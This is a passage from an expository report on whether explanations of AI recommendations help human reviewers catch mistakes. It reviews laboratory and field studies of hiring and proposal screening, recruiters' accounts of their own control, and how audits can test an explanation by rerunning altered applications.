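An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) produced a result close to the invented case. The researchers asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photos with technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. The plainest display showed only the overall advice. The richest also showed the AI's separate conclusions from the photos and the specifications, along with written explanations. People with the richest display followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% for those with the plainest, but they overruled only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%.

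When the photos and the specifications led to the same conclusion, showing people both conclusions made them follow the advice more. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, showing them didn't change people's decisions. A hiring tool that gives matching scores for a CV and a cover letter might reassure recruiters in the same way, even if the match isn't a sign of accuracy.

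Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations brought no further improvement.

### Screening CVs with advice

Five online experiments tested AI advice on a hiring task with a total of 1,403 students and human resources (HR) employees. Each participant played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company and judged 16 two-page CVs against a list of criteria. Half of the applicants met the criteria. Most participants also saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was right 75% of the time.

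Three of the experiments, with 791 students, tested explanations. Two used heatmaps, which coloured the words on the CV by how much they supposedly affected the AI's decision. The third used a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. The bars should have made some mistakes easy to spot, for example when every bar was green but the AI rated the applicant unsuitable.

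Neither the heatmaps nor the bars significantly reduced overreliance or improved accuracy compared with unexplained advice. When the advice was wrong, participants who received it did worse than those who had no advice. In the first heatmap experiment, participants with explanations outperformed those with no advice, but did not clearly outperform those with unexplained advice.

The bars did affect confidence. Participants who got wrong advice without an explanation were less sure of their decisions than people who had no advice, while those who got wrong advice with bars were more sure. The researchers suggest that the bars may have helped some participants spot a mistake and overrule it confidently. That should also have raised accuracy, which didn't rise significantly. The bars may instead have reassured participants who were following wrong advice.

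These experiments were simpler than most recruiting because they had strict criteria and no real consequences. The HR employees took part only in an experiment that tested whether advice from a person and advice from an AI had different effects. They behaved much like the students, but nobody tested whether explanations would have helped them.

A recommendation can be very persuasive even without an explanation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Names and memberships on the CVs suggested that two of the four were White and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

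For high-status jobs such as construction manager, participants without AI advice were about as likely to favour White applicants as the others. The chance that participants favoured White applicants rose to 90% when the AI recommended only those applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often shifted towards them.

The recommendations appeared as green ticks and red crosses. The instructions said that information about the AI's reasons might also appear, but Wilson and colleagues did not compare people who were given this information with people who weren't. Their experiment therefore measures how the recommendations influenced people, but not whether explanations can counteract that influence.

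Every applicant the AI recommended was qualified, so this bias was visible only in the pattern across applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends that experiments also measure whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than others.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

People often like explanations that don't help them. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany part of a recruiting dashboard modelled on a real product. The top-ranked applicant had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the applicants below, and the dashboard did not explain the ranking. Each manager then saw a second version that added either a list of important features, a set of counterfactuals headed "What if?", or the general ranking criteria.

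The managers rated all three additions as improvements, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The gains were clear only among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as medium or high. Kalff and Simbeck tested understanding by giving the managers five statements about each dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills." The managers could answer yes, no or "you can't tell". The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after each addition. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

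| Addition | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average, so most groups did only moderately better than chance. The ranking criteria lowered the scores of all three groups that saw them, even though managers had rated the version with the criteria more highly.

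Kalff and Simbeck point out a problem with the one clear success. The managers who improved from 1.98 to 3.35 correct answers had the lowest starting score in the table, although everyone had started with the same dashboard. A group that scores unusually low by chance will tend to score higher the second time, whatever it sees. The other two groups with high AI knowledge started at about 2.4 on average. Measured from that baseline, the gain is about 1 correct answer instead of 1.4, which is still substantial.

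Nobody in this experiment accepted or rejected an applicant, so the results don't show whether the managers who understood the dashboard better would have caught more mistakes.

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, in *Creating Healthy Friction*, tested whether it mattered that an explanation came from the model. Ten job seekers, ten company representatives and ten recruiters each chose the best match from a list of five jobs or candidates. They did this twice, once with explanations based on the model's weights and once with explanations based on random weights. Their choices scored 1.03 out of 3 on average with the real explanations and 1.33 with the random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated the real explanations slightly higher for trust, usefulness and transparency, but these differences weren't significant either.

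This doesn't show that random explanations are as good as real ones. The experiment had only 30 participants, and most kept their first choice because they saw the same list both times. The real explanations may not have been faithful, because they were based on attention weights, which are a doubtful guide to what a model did.

The participants' comments are more informative. Both versions of the explanation cited the same facts about a candidate and differed only in the importance they gave each fact. Many company representatives and recruiters chose a candidate whose work experience resembled the job, and described this experience as the model's main reason even when the random explanation gave it below-average importance. The facts may have helped them choose, but they learned little about the model because they were, in effect, attributing their own reasons to it.

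An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. Participants got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

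### Tasks in which explanations helped

The same researchers got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT. They gave 80 people ten questions each, with answers from an AI that was right on six. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right, more than the AI's 60%.

With the explanations, participants agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, up from 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%. Explanations written by human experts helped less. Each version had only 20 participants, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a comparable experiment with visual puzzles, people given a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any version, though the differences between versions weren't statistically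 significant.

The best evidence from professionals comes from two experiments by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards for defects. All saw an AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Half also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

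Senoner and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on normal and abnormal images so that the rare abnormal group counts equally. With heatmaps, it rose from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. The heatmaps didn't slow either group down.

The table compares these results with the earlier ones, giving figures for people without and with the explanations. The AI's reported performance implies that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. For the boards, X-rays and cars, the last column can be calculated from the other three. It gives ordinary accuracy, not balanced accuracy.

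| Task | AI right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hiring tool | 75% | 90% → 94% | 30% → 20% | 75% → 75.5% |
| Used-car prices | 75% | 67.8% → 77.4% | 43.8% → 35.4% | 62% → 67% |
| Chest X-rays | 90% | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% | 71% → 79% |
| Circuit boards | 97.5% | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% | 93% → 99% |
| LSAT questions | 60% | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% | 48.5% → 72.5% |

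In the factory and on the LSAT, people followed more correct advice and corrected more wrong advice. The radiologists became more accurate only because they followed more correct advice. They corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes with the heatmaps than without them, but each radiologist saw only five mistakes, so this difference could be due to chance.

Even in the factory, catching more of the AI's mistakes added only about a quarter of a percentage point to ordinary accuracy, because the AI made so few. Accuracy rose by about 5 points in total, nearly all of it because workers no longer overruled correct scores.

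A hospital may still be right to use the heatmaps, because they reduced false alarms and radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions with or without them. But making people follow the AI more often helps only if the AI is usually right. Senoner and colleagues could establish that because they knew which boards had defects and which X-rays showed lesions. An employer rarely has comparable evidence about the people its tool would reject.

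### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations help in some tasks and not others because people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they would gain by being right. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

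They tested this account on 731 people with computer-generated mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted a path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The highlighted path didn't reduce overreliance in small mazes, because people could easily find the exit themselves. It didn't clearly help in medium-sized mazes either. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people with the highlighted path followed fewer wrong suggestions, because tracing a path is much easier than searching the whole maze.

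The format of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. These directions didn't reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. In another version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw that version followed a wrong suggestion, which suggests that people readily overrule an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

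This account fits the factory result, because a worker can compare a highlighted patch with the same spot on the faultless board in seconds. It may also fit the LSAT result, since a reader can compare each step of a written argument with the question.

It could also explain the failures with CVs. A green bar for management experience is easy to read but slow to check, because the reviewer has to find the relevant jobs and decide whether they count. A heatmap shows where to look but not what the AI concluded from the words there. In both cases, the reviewer still has to do most of the original task.

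Claims about the same applicant also differ in how much effort they take to check. A recruiter with three minutes for Dana's application can check in ten seconds whether Dana has a certificate. To check whether Dana lacks depth of experience, the recruiter has to read about every job Dana has held and decide what depth means, so the recruiter is likely to accept or ignore the claim without checking it.

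Some participants in the experiment by Schellingerhout and colleagues asked for explanations that were easier to check. They wanted explicit references to the CV and the job advertisement, such as a statement that the job requires two years of experience and that the candidate has them. A tool could also link each claim to the line of the CV that supports it.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes between helping people consider the evidence themselves and helping them understand the AI and its reliability. Links to the CV serve the first purpose, since they can help a reviewer catch factual mistakes but don't describe how the model produced its score.

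In the maze experiments, however, Vasconcelos and colleagues designed every wrong suggestion to come with a visible error. This is an important limit because a hiring tool can support a wrong recommendation with true statements, and checking those statements won't expose the mistake.

### Expertise, time and pay

Evidence is mixed on whether experts, who have more knowledge to compare explanations with, gain more from them than other people do. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7-point gain among factory workers. Most people can see a missing component once they know where to look. The radiologists had 13.5 years of experience on average, yet the heatmaps didn't help them correct more of the AI's mistakes.

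Expertise probably matters more when the reviewer has to judge a reason. A recruiter who knows the job may see that the tool should have counted a candidate's freelance work as relevant experience, while a newcomer may accept the tool's lower total. None of these experiments tested this directly, because none gave experienced recruiters both right and wrong advice, with and without explanations.

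More time alone doesn't help. When participants in the CV experiments had unlimited time, those with heatmaps followed correct advice more often than those without, but they still didn't follow wrong advice significantly less often. Factory workers spent about five seconds on each board with or without heatmaps, but those with heatmaps did much better. Reviewers seem to need a quick way to check the advice more than they need extra time.

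Software can also slow people down, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance. But participants also followed correct advice less often, and they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. An employer that chose software based on which version recruiters preferred could easily end up with one that made them perform worse.

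Rewards also matter. In one maze experiment, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Recruiters often have an incentive to favor speed over accuracy, because employers can count the files they review more easily than their mistaken rejections. A recruiter who gains nothing by catching a mistake may not find even an easy check worthwhile.

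### Knowledge that only the reviewer has

A reviewer may know something important that isn't in the file. Suppose Dana tells the recruiter by phone that her fourteen-month employment gap was parental leave. The recruiter can use this to correct the tool's assessment, unless the tool's explanation leads her to disregard it.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people in the role of hiring managers. Each application consisted of ratings from 1 to 5. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest effect on the right answer. They knew the AI didn't have this rating.

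In every round, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning. The reasoning was an edited chain of thought, which a recruiter could use in the same way as a post-hoc explanation.

Once participants had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw the short version and 81.7% if they saw the long one. All three groups became more accurate than in the first 20 rounds, by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Seeing the reasoning apparently made people less willing to act on information that only they had.

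Part of the difference may also have arisen because people who saw the reasoning had less room to improve. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning made them slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when they knew no more than the AI. But agreement also fell less among people who saw the reasoning, even though everyone knew that the AI lacked the most important rating.

The task was artificial, with three ratings per applicant and a formula that determined who should be hired. The participants weren't professional recruiters, who might trust their own knowledge more. The participants also saw their extra information as a clear number on the screen. A recruiter who has only an impression from a phone call may find it harder to keep trusting that impression when the tool presents a fluent argument against it.

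All the experiments in this section used staged tasks, unlike an experiment at the funding programme MIT Solve, in which people screened real proposals. Staging lets researchers decide what the right answer is and count mistakes exactly, but it leaves out much of what makes selection difficult, including disagreement about what a good applicant is.

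## Field evidence from organisations that select people and projects

MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme, runs yearly competitions for startups that use technology to tackle social problems. Its 2024 competitions drew more than 2,200 applications. Staff usually reject about half of applications in a first screening, and outside judges pick finalists from the rest. Each winner gets $10,000, nine months of support and access to further funding. The screening had become too much work for the staff, so the programme's directors and a group of researchers tested whether an AI could help. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe the test in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024).

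### The MIT Solve experiment

The researchers picked 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to a competition on access to health care. A group of 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and other affiliates) and 156 community screeners (students and recent graduates) made a total of 3,002 decisions to pass or fail a proposal.

Each screener worked in two of three conditions. In one, screeners saw no recommendation. In another, they saw whether the AI would pass or fail the proposal on each criterion. In the third, they also saw a written rationale of about 200 words for each recommendation. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes. All screeners could read the full proposal and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the condition without recommendations offered some help from AI.

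MIT Solve rejects a proposal that fails any of five criteria. Its staff consider three of them objective: the product must be at least a prototype, address the competition's question and depend on technology. They consider the other two subjective: the application must be complete and understandable, and good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

The researchers prompted the AI, GPT-4, separately for each criterion. Each prompt contained the criterion, one past proposal that had met it and one that had not, and an instruction to pass only proposals that clearly met it. GPT-4 reasoned step by step and estimated the probability that the new proposal met the criterion. A proposal needed at least 75% on every criterion to pass. Lane and colleagues chose this cut-off, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals. The AI passed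 20 of the 48 proposals.

GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before giving a probability, so the rationale is closer to a chain of thought than to a strictly post-hoc explanation. The researchers still describe the rationales as plausible narratives, not as a record of how the model decided. The rationales also left out the cut-off, which the researchers applied afterwards. A startup that GPT-4 rated 70% likely to have a prototype would fail that criterion, and a screener who read the rationale wouldn't learn that the startup would have passed with a lower cut-off.

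### How often screeners followed the AI

Screeners who saw no recommendations made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time, so some of the agreement in the other two conditions would have happened anyway. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's, broken down by what the AI recommended.

| AI's recommendation | Not shown | Shown alone | Shown with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
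| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. Adding a rationale raised agreement by only 2 percentage points overall, and it made no clear difference when the AI recommended a pass or an objective failure. But when the AI recommended a subjective failure, the rationale raised agreement by about 12 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

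One explanation is that objective claims are easier to check, as the highlighted paths in the large mazes were. A screener can look up whether a startup has a prototype, but has to judge whether its proposal deserves a reviewer's time. Screeners who saw no recommendations passed 76% of the proposals that the AI failed on subjective grounds, and some told the researchers they tend to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Unlike a "fail" on its own, a rationale gives them an argument against doing so.

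The AI shifted experts' decisions about as much as those of community screeners, except that a rationale for passing a proposal had more effect on the community screeners. Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers, says in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but usually ended up agreeing with them. The AI didn't save time, though the timer left little time that could be saved.

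The researchers also counted mouse clicks, as a sign of how closely people examined a proposal. They concluded that people who saw rationales and clicked more were more likely to overrule the AI when it failed a proposal on objective criteria, but their regression supports a weaker claim. Among screeners without recommendations, those who clicked more rejected more of these proposals. Rationales weakened this relationship, from a slope of −0.39 to −0.11, but didn't reverse it, so people who saw rationales and clicked more were no more likely to pass the proposals.

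### Judging decisions without a right answer

Screeners overruled 27% of the AI recommendations they saw without a rationale and 25% of those with one. In about four out of five of these cases, they approved a proposal that the AI had rejected. The 2024 paper doesn't report how many overrides were correct, because nobody knew which startups would succeed.

Lane and colleagues used expert opinion instead. MIT Solve judges each scored six of the 48 proposals for alignment, innovativeness, feasibility and impact, and the researchers averaged the scores for each proposal. If screening works well, the proposals people pass should score higher than the ones they fail.

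For innovativeness, the gap between passed and failed proposals was 0.15 points without recommendations, 0.37 with recommendations alone and 0.31 with rationales. For feasibility, the gaps were 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44. By this measure, both kinds of AI help improved screening. The paper says that recommendations alone did best, but the differences between the two AI conditions are small compared with their margins of error. Those margins may also be too narrow, because all 3,002 decisions concern the same 48 proposals.

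The judges' scores also measure agreement with MIT Solve's idea of a good proposal, so an unconventional startup could score badly and still help many people. Because the gap combines both kinds of mistake, it can't show whether rationales led screeners to reject more good proposals or pass more bad ones.

### From an advantage to a paradox

*The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the 2024 paper for managers, calls written rationales "particularly effective" for subjective criteria. Its evidence is that screeners followed the AI more often, which is a success only if the AI was right.

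Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reinterpret the same 3,002 decisions. The paradox is that explanations are supposed to strengthen human judgement but made people rely more on the AI. The paper focuses on whether screeners agreed with the AI, whereas the 2024 paper focused on whether they passed a proposal. It also gives more prominence to the comparison of quality, a supplementary analysis in the 2024 paper, and reports that rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone. In a new analysis, screeners agreed with the AI more when the rationales were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria.

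According to the 2025 paper, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. The rates in the table suggest that this figure means 19 percentage points and combines both AI conditions, so it mostly measures the effect of seeing a recommendation at all. The evidence against rationales is the extra 12 points on subjective failures, which involved only 17 of the 48 proposals.

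A newer version goes further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations alone improved decisions while recommendations with rationales did not. This version compares each decision with the verdict of an expert panel, which had four members according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. With a verdict on each proposal, the researchers could count mistakes. They found that rationales substantially increased the number of good proposals that screeners rejected, and reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI. Neither article gives the rates. (Wright also describes all 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, although 156 of them were students and recent graduates.)

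Every version found that rationales increase agreement. The finding about quality has changed, since the 2025 paper reported that both AI conditions did better than people without recommendations. The new benchmark may explain the difference, because with so few proposals, a different verdict on several of them could substantially affect the result. The harm to quality is therefore less certain than the increase in agreement.

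Several laboratory experiments also found that explanations led people to follow more advice without making them better at spotting mistakes. The MIT Solve study adds evidence that this can happen when an organisation's own staff screen real applications against its own criteria, mainly where those criteria require judgement. The results come from one competition and an AI that used a 2024 model and that the researchers had deliberately made stricter than the screeners. An AI more lenient than its reviewers might lead them to make the opposite mistake.

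### How recruiters describe their own control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025. All had used generative AI in hiring, and 14 discussed ChatGPT. The recruiters believed they had the final say, and often said the AI made no decisions or did only low-level tasks.

Surati and colleagues consider this incomplete because recruiters also used AI to define the qualifications for a job, write the rubric for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. They call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the information people later base their decisions on.

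This makes it harder to say whose reason a recruiter is giving. Suppose a recruiter interviews Dana, reads an AI-written summary of the interview, and rejects her for lacking the "depth of experience" that the rubric asks for. The recruiter made the decision and can sincerely give that reason. But an AI may have put depth in the rubric and left Dana's best example of it out of the summary. An explanation of Dana's score wouldn't reveal either influence.

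Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI, because their managers wanted it, applicants were using it, and they needed to get through more work. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues saw a risk that recruiters, especially junior ones, would lose skills. A recruiter who has rarely judged applications without AI may struggle to tell when a well-written rationale is wrong.

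These are recruiters' own accounts, and the researchers didn't compare them with records of the recruiters' actual decisions. Nearly all the participants were among 560 people the researchers had contacted on LinkedIn, and three withheld details because of company policy. The study shows that recruiters can feel in control while AI shapes much of their work, but not how common this is or how many decisions it changes.

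Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Foege (2026), in *AI no matter what*, interviewed 15 recruiters and found that transparency was central to whether they trusted an AI system, and that it had several dimensions. Giving a reason for each score would therefore meet only part of their demand for transparency. More trust isn't always an improvement. The HR managers, for example, preferred a dashboard that they understood less well.

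Several of the MIT Solve screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation. Lane and colleagues think this could protect independent judgement, especially on subjective criteria, but note that it would take more time and effort. Asking for opinions first would also give the organisation a record of each screener's initial view, which would make later changes of mind easy to count.

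### What an employer can learn from its vendor

An employer that wants to explain a score often has to rely on the company that sold it the tool. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research on hiring software and three laws that regulate it. They found that employers can't inspect their vendors' algorithms and often get only high-level summaries of how the tools work, even though the employers are legally liable for discrimination. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits, but vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets.

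The vendor may not know everything that led to a score either, because one system can contain parts from several companies. Suppose one company's software misreads a two-column CV and drops a job. Another company's ranking model then gives the applicant a low score, with short experience as the stated reason. As in the earlier case of Dana's missing freelance years, this explanation is faithful but rests on a wrong fact. The company that built the ranking model could test the explanation thoroughly and find nothing wrong, but a reviewer could find the mistake by opening the original CV.

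Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors update their CV readers, retrain their models and adjust their thresholds, while the laws treat a system as something an auditor can check once a year. An employer that tests its tool's explanations in March may be sending applicants explanations from a different model by September.

MIT Solve's staff had helped to design the AI, so unlike most buyers, they could know that it was strict partly because of the prompt and the 75% cut-off. An employer that bought the same system might see only a confidently worded rationale and conclude that the applicants were weak. But even MIT Solve depended on a vendor, OpenAI, which had built GPT-4.

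### Human review on a Danish job platform

Reviewers can sometimes improve on an AI's choices without seeing any explanation of them. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search for candidates in a database of more than 180,000 CVs, with names, photos, birth dates and gender hidden. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of recommended candidates for each job. They can check the list or skip it and start their own search.

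Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They measured fairness by comparing how often qualified women and qualified men were selected. Lists that recruiters made on their own were fairer than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

Kaya and Bogers's results support human review. Their study compared ways of finding candidates, not lists with and without explanations, so it provides no evidence for or against explaining the AI's choices to the reviewer.

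The recruiters had more freedom than the screeners at MIT Solve, who could only pass or fail the proposal in front of them. Jobindex's recruiters viewed an average of about 106 CVs and contacted about 23 people per job, so they could make up for a poor list by looking elsewhere. That may be one reason their review helped. But Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters made less effort.

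The Danish comparison also lacked the random assignment used in the MIT Solve experiment. Jobindex's recruiters decided when to check the AI's list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. Some of the difference in fairness may therefore come from the jobs rather than from how the recruiters worked.

A fair list doesn't necessarily contain the best candidates. Jobindex has data on how people responded when its recruiters contacted them, but not on whom the companies hired. About 15% responded positively, 14% responded negatively and the rest didn't respond. Even with more than 1.3 million contacts, the study can't show whether recruiters who checked the AI's list found people who were better at the job.

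## Audits that use an explanation as a hypothesis to test

Screeners at MIT Solve read the AI's rationales while deciding, with a timer running. An auditor reads the same kind of text after the decision and has time to run the tool again. If the rationale is that Dana "lacks the depth of experience this role demands", the auditor can test it by adding experience to a copy of Dana's file, rerunning the tool and seeing whether the result changes.

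This use is probably the strongest argument for keeping post-hoc explanations, because it doesn't require them to be faithful. The auditor can use a true reason to decide where to look, and can rule out a false one with a few reruns. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend that business researchers use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses but not to confirm them.

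An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. Compare the facts in the explanation with the application.
2. Decide whether the stated reason is relevant to the job.
3. Change the cited factor and rerun the file.
4. Change plausible factors that the explanation doesn't cite, and rerun the file.
5. Repeat the changes on many files and look for a pattern.
6. Correct the decision, the system or both.

### Checking a single explanation

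A reader can check an explanation's factual claims using only the file. Rastogi's models often listed a fact as missing when the profile contained it, and models also make the opposite mistake. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four open-weight models to mark which qualifications a CV gave evidence for. All four reliably detected qualifications that the researchers added. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, the detection rate for the removals ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A tool can therefore credit an applicant with a skill that her CV doesn't show, and she has no reason to complain.

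Reviewers can check some claims only by comparing the applicant's CV with another applicant's. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates. Some models described the two as equal, then chose one, citing its "better formatting", although the CVs were formatted alike.

People must judge whether a reason is relevant to the job, and they will judge better if the employer wrote down the job's requirements beforehand. Otherwise, almost any sensible-sounding reason can look relevant once it appears in the tool's explanation.

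The reruns must also allow for chance variation. Gao and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated each decision as deterministic. Roy and colleagues used the same setting but still ran every file 20 times. An auditor can find out which approach a tool needs by submitting the same file several times.

If the tool compares applicants with each other, their order also matters. All four models in Roy and colleagues' study chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who changes Dana's CV should therefore keep it in the same place in the list or test every order.

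### An audit of 400 files

In an invented example, Dana complains that her parental leave counted against her, and her employer decides to test whether its selection tool counts career gaps against applicants. It takes 400 past applications and makes two versions of each, one that states a fourteen-month career gap and one that doesn't. The tool's decisions are as follows.

| | Advances with the gap | Rejected with the gap |
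|---|---|---|
| **Advances without the gap** | 130 | 28 |
| **Rejected without the gap** | 10 | 232 |

Without the gap, 158 applicants advance, or 39.5%. With it, 140 advance, or 35%. The gap therefore lowers the rate by 4.5 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain this difference. It uses only the 38 files where the decision changed. If the gap made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, as in 38 tosses of a fair coin, and about 19 would go each way. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

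$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(28-10)^2}{28+10}=\frac{18^2}{38}\approx 8.53$$

Here b is the number of files that advance only without the gap, and c is the number that advance only with it. If the gap made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004). The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1.5 to 7.5 points, so the audit gives much better evidence that an effect exists than of its exact size.

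In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) use a slightly more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives a test statistic of 7.61 and a p-value of about 0.006. When fewer than 25 decisions change, they instead calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. The exact method gives a p-value of about 0.005 here, so the choice of version doesn't matter.

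They also report a flip rate, the share of files that enter or leave the shortlist. If advancing counts as making the shortlist, the rate is 38/400, or 9.5%, which falls under "investigate" in their scheme. But the rate would be the same if 19 decisions had changed in each direction, so it can't show by itself that the gap hurts applicants.

The p-value means less if the auditor tried many details and reported the most striking one. Yashwant and colleagues made up to 90 comparisons and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets stricter thresholds as the number of tests grows. If the employer had tested 20 details and only the gap had a low p-value, that p-value would have to be at or below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and it would not be. Dana's complaint gave the employer a reason to test the gap before seeing any results. An employer that found the gap by searching could test it again on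 new files.

The edit may also change more than the gap. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a language model writing altered CVs may change the qualifications too. They first generate a neutral CV, then add the personal details in a separate step, with instructions to keep the qualifications fixed. If a language model also judges the CVs, they recommend using one from a different family, so that its own style doesn't influence its judgments.

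Their example also shows the problem with changing several attributes at once. The neutral candidate is a young man who lives nearby and speaks only French. One altered version is an older woman who lives far away and speaks both French and English. If her ranking fell, nobody could tell which difference caused it.

### What the audit shows about one applicant

The result is good evidence that, in this version of the tool, a stated gap lowers the chance of advancing for applications like these. The explanations cited the gap in only 3 of the 38 pairs where the decision changed, so an auditor who read only the explanations would probably have missed this effect.

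Identifying the applicants who were affected is harder. If the gap never helps anyone, it caused about 18 of the 38 changes (28 minus 10), and chance caused the other 20. At least 15 of those 18 applicants would have received explanations that didn't mention the gap. If Dana is one of the 28 who advance only without the gap, the probability that it caused her rejection is about 18/28, or 64%. That estimate is too low if the gap helped some of the 10 who advance only with it, because chance then caused fewer of the changes.

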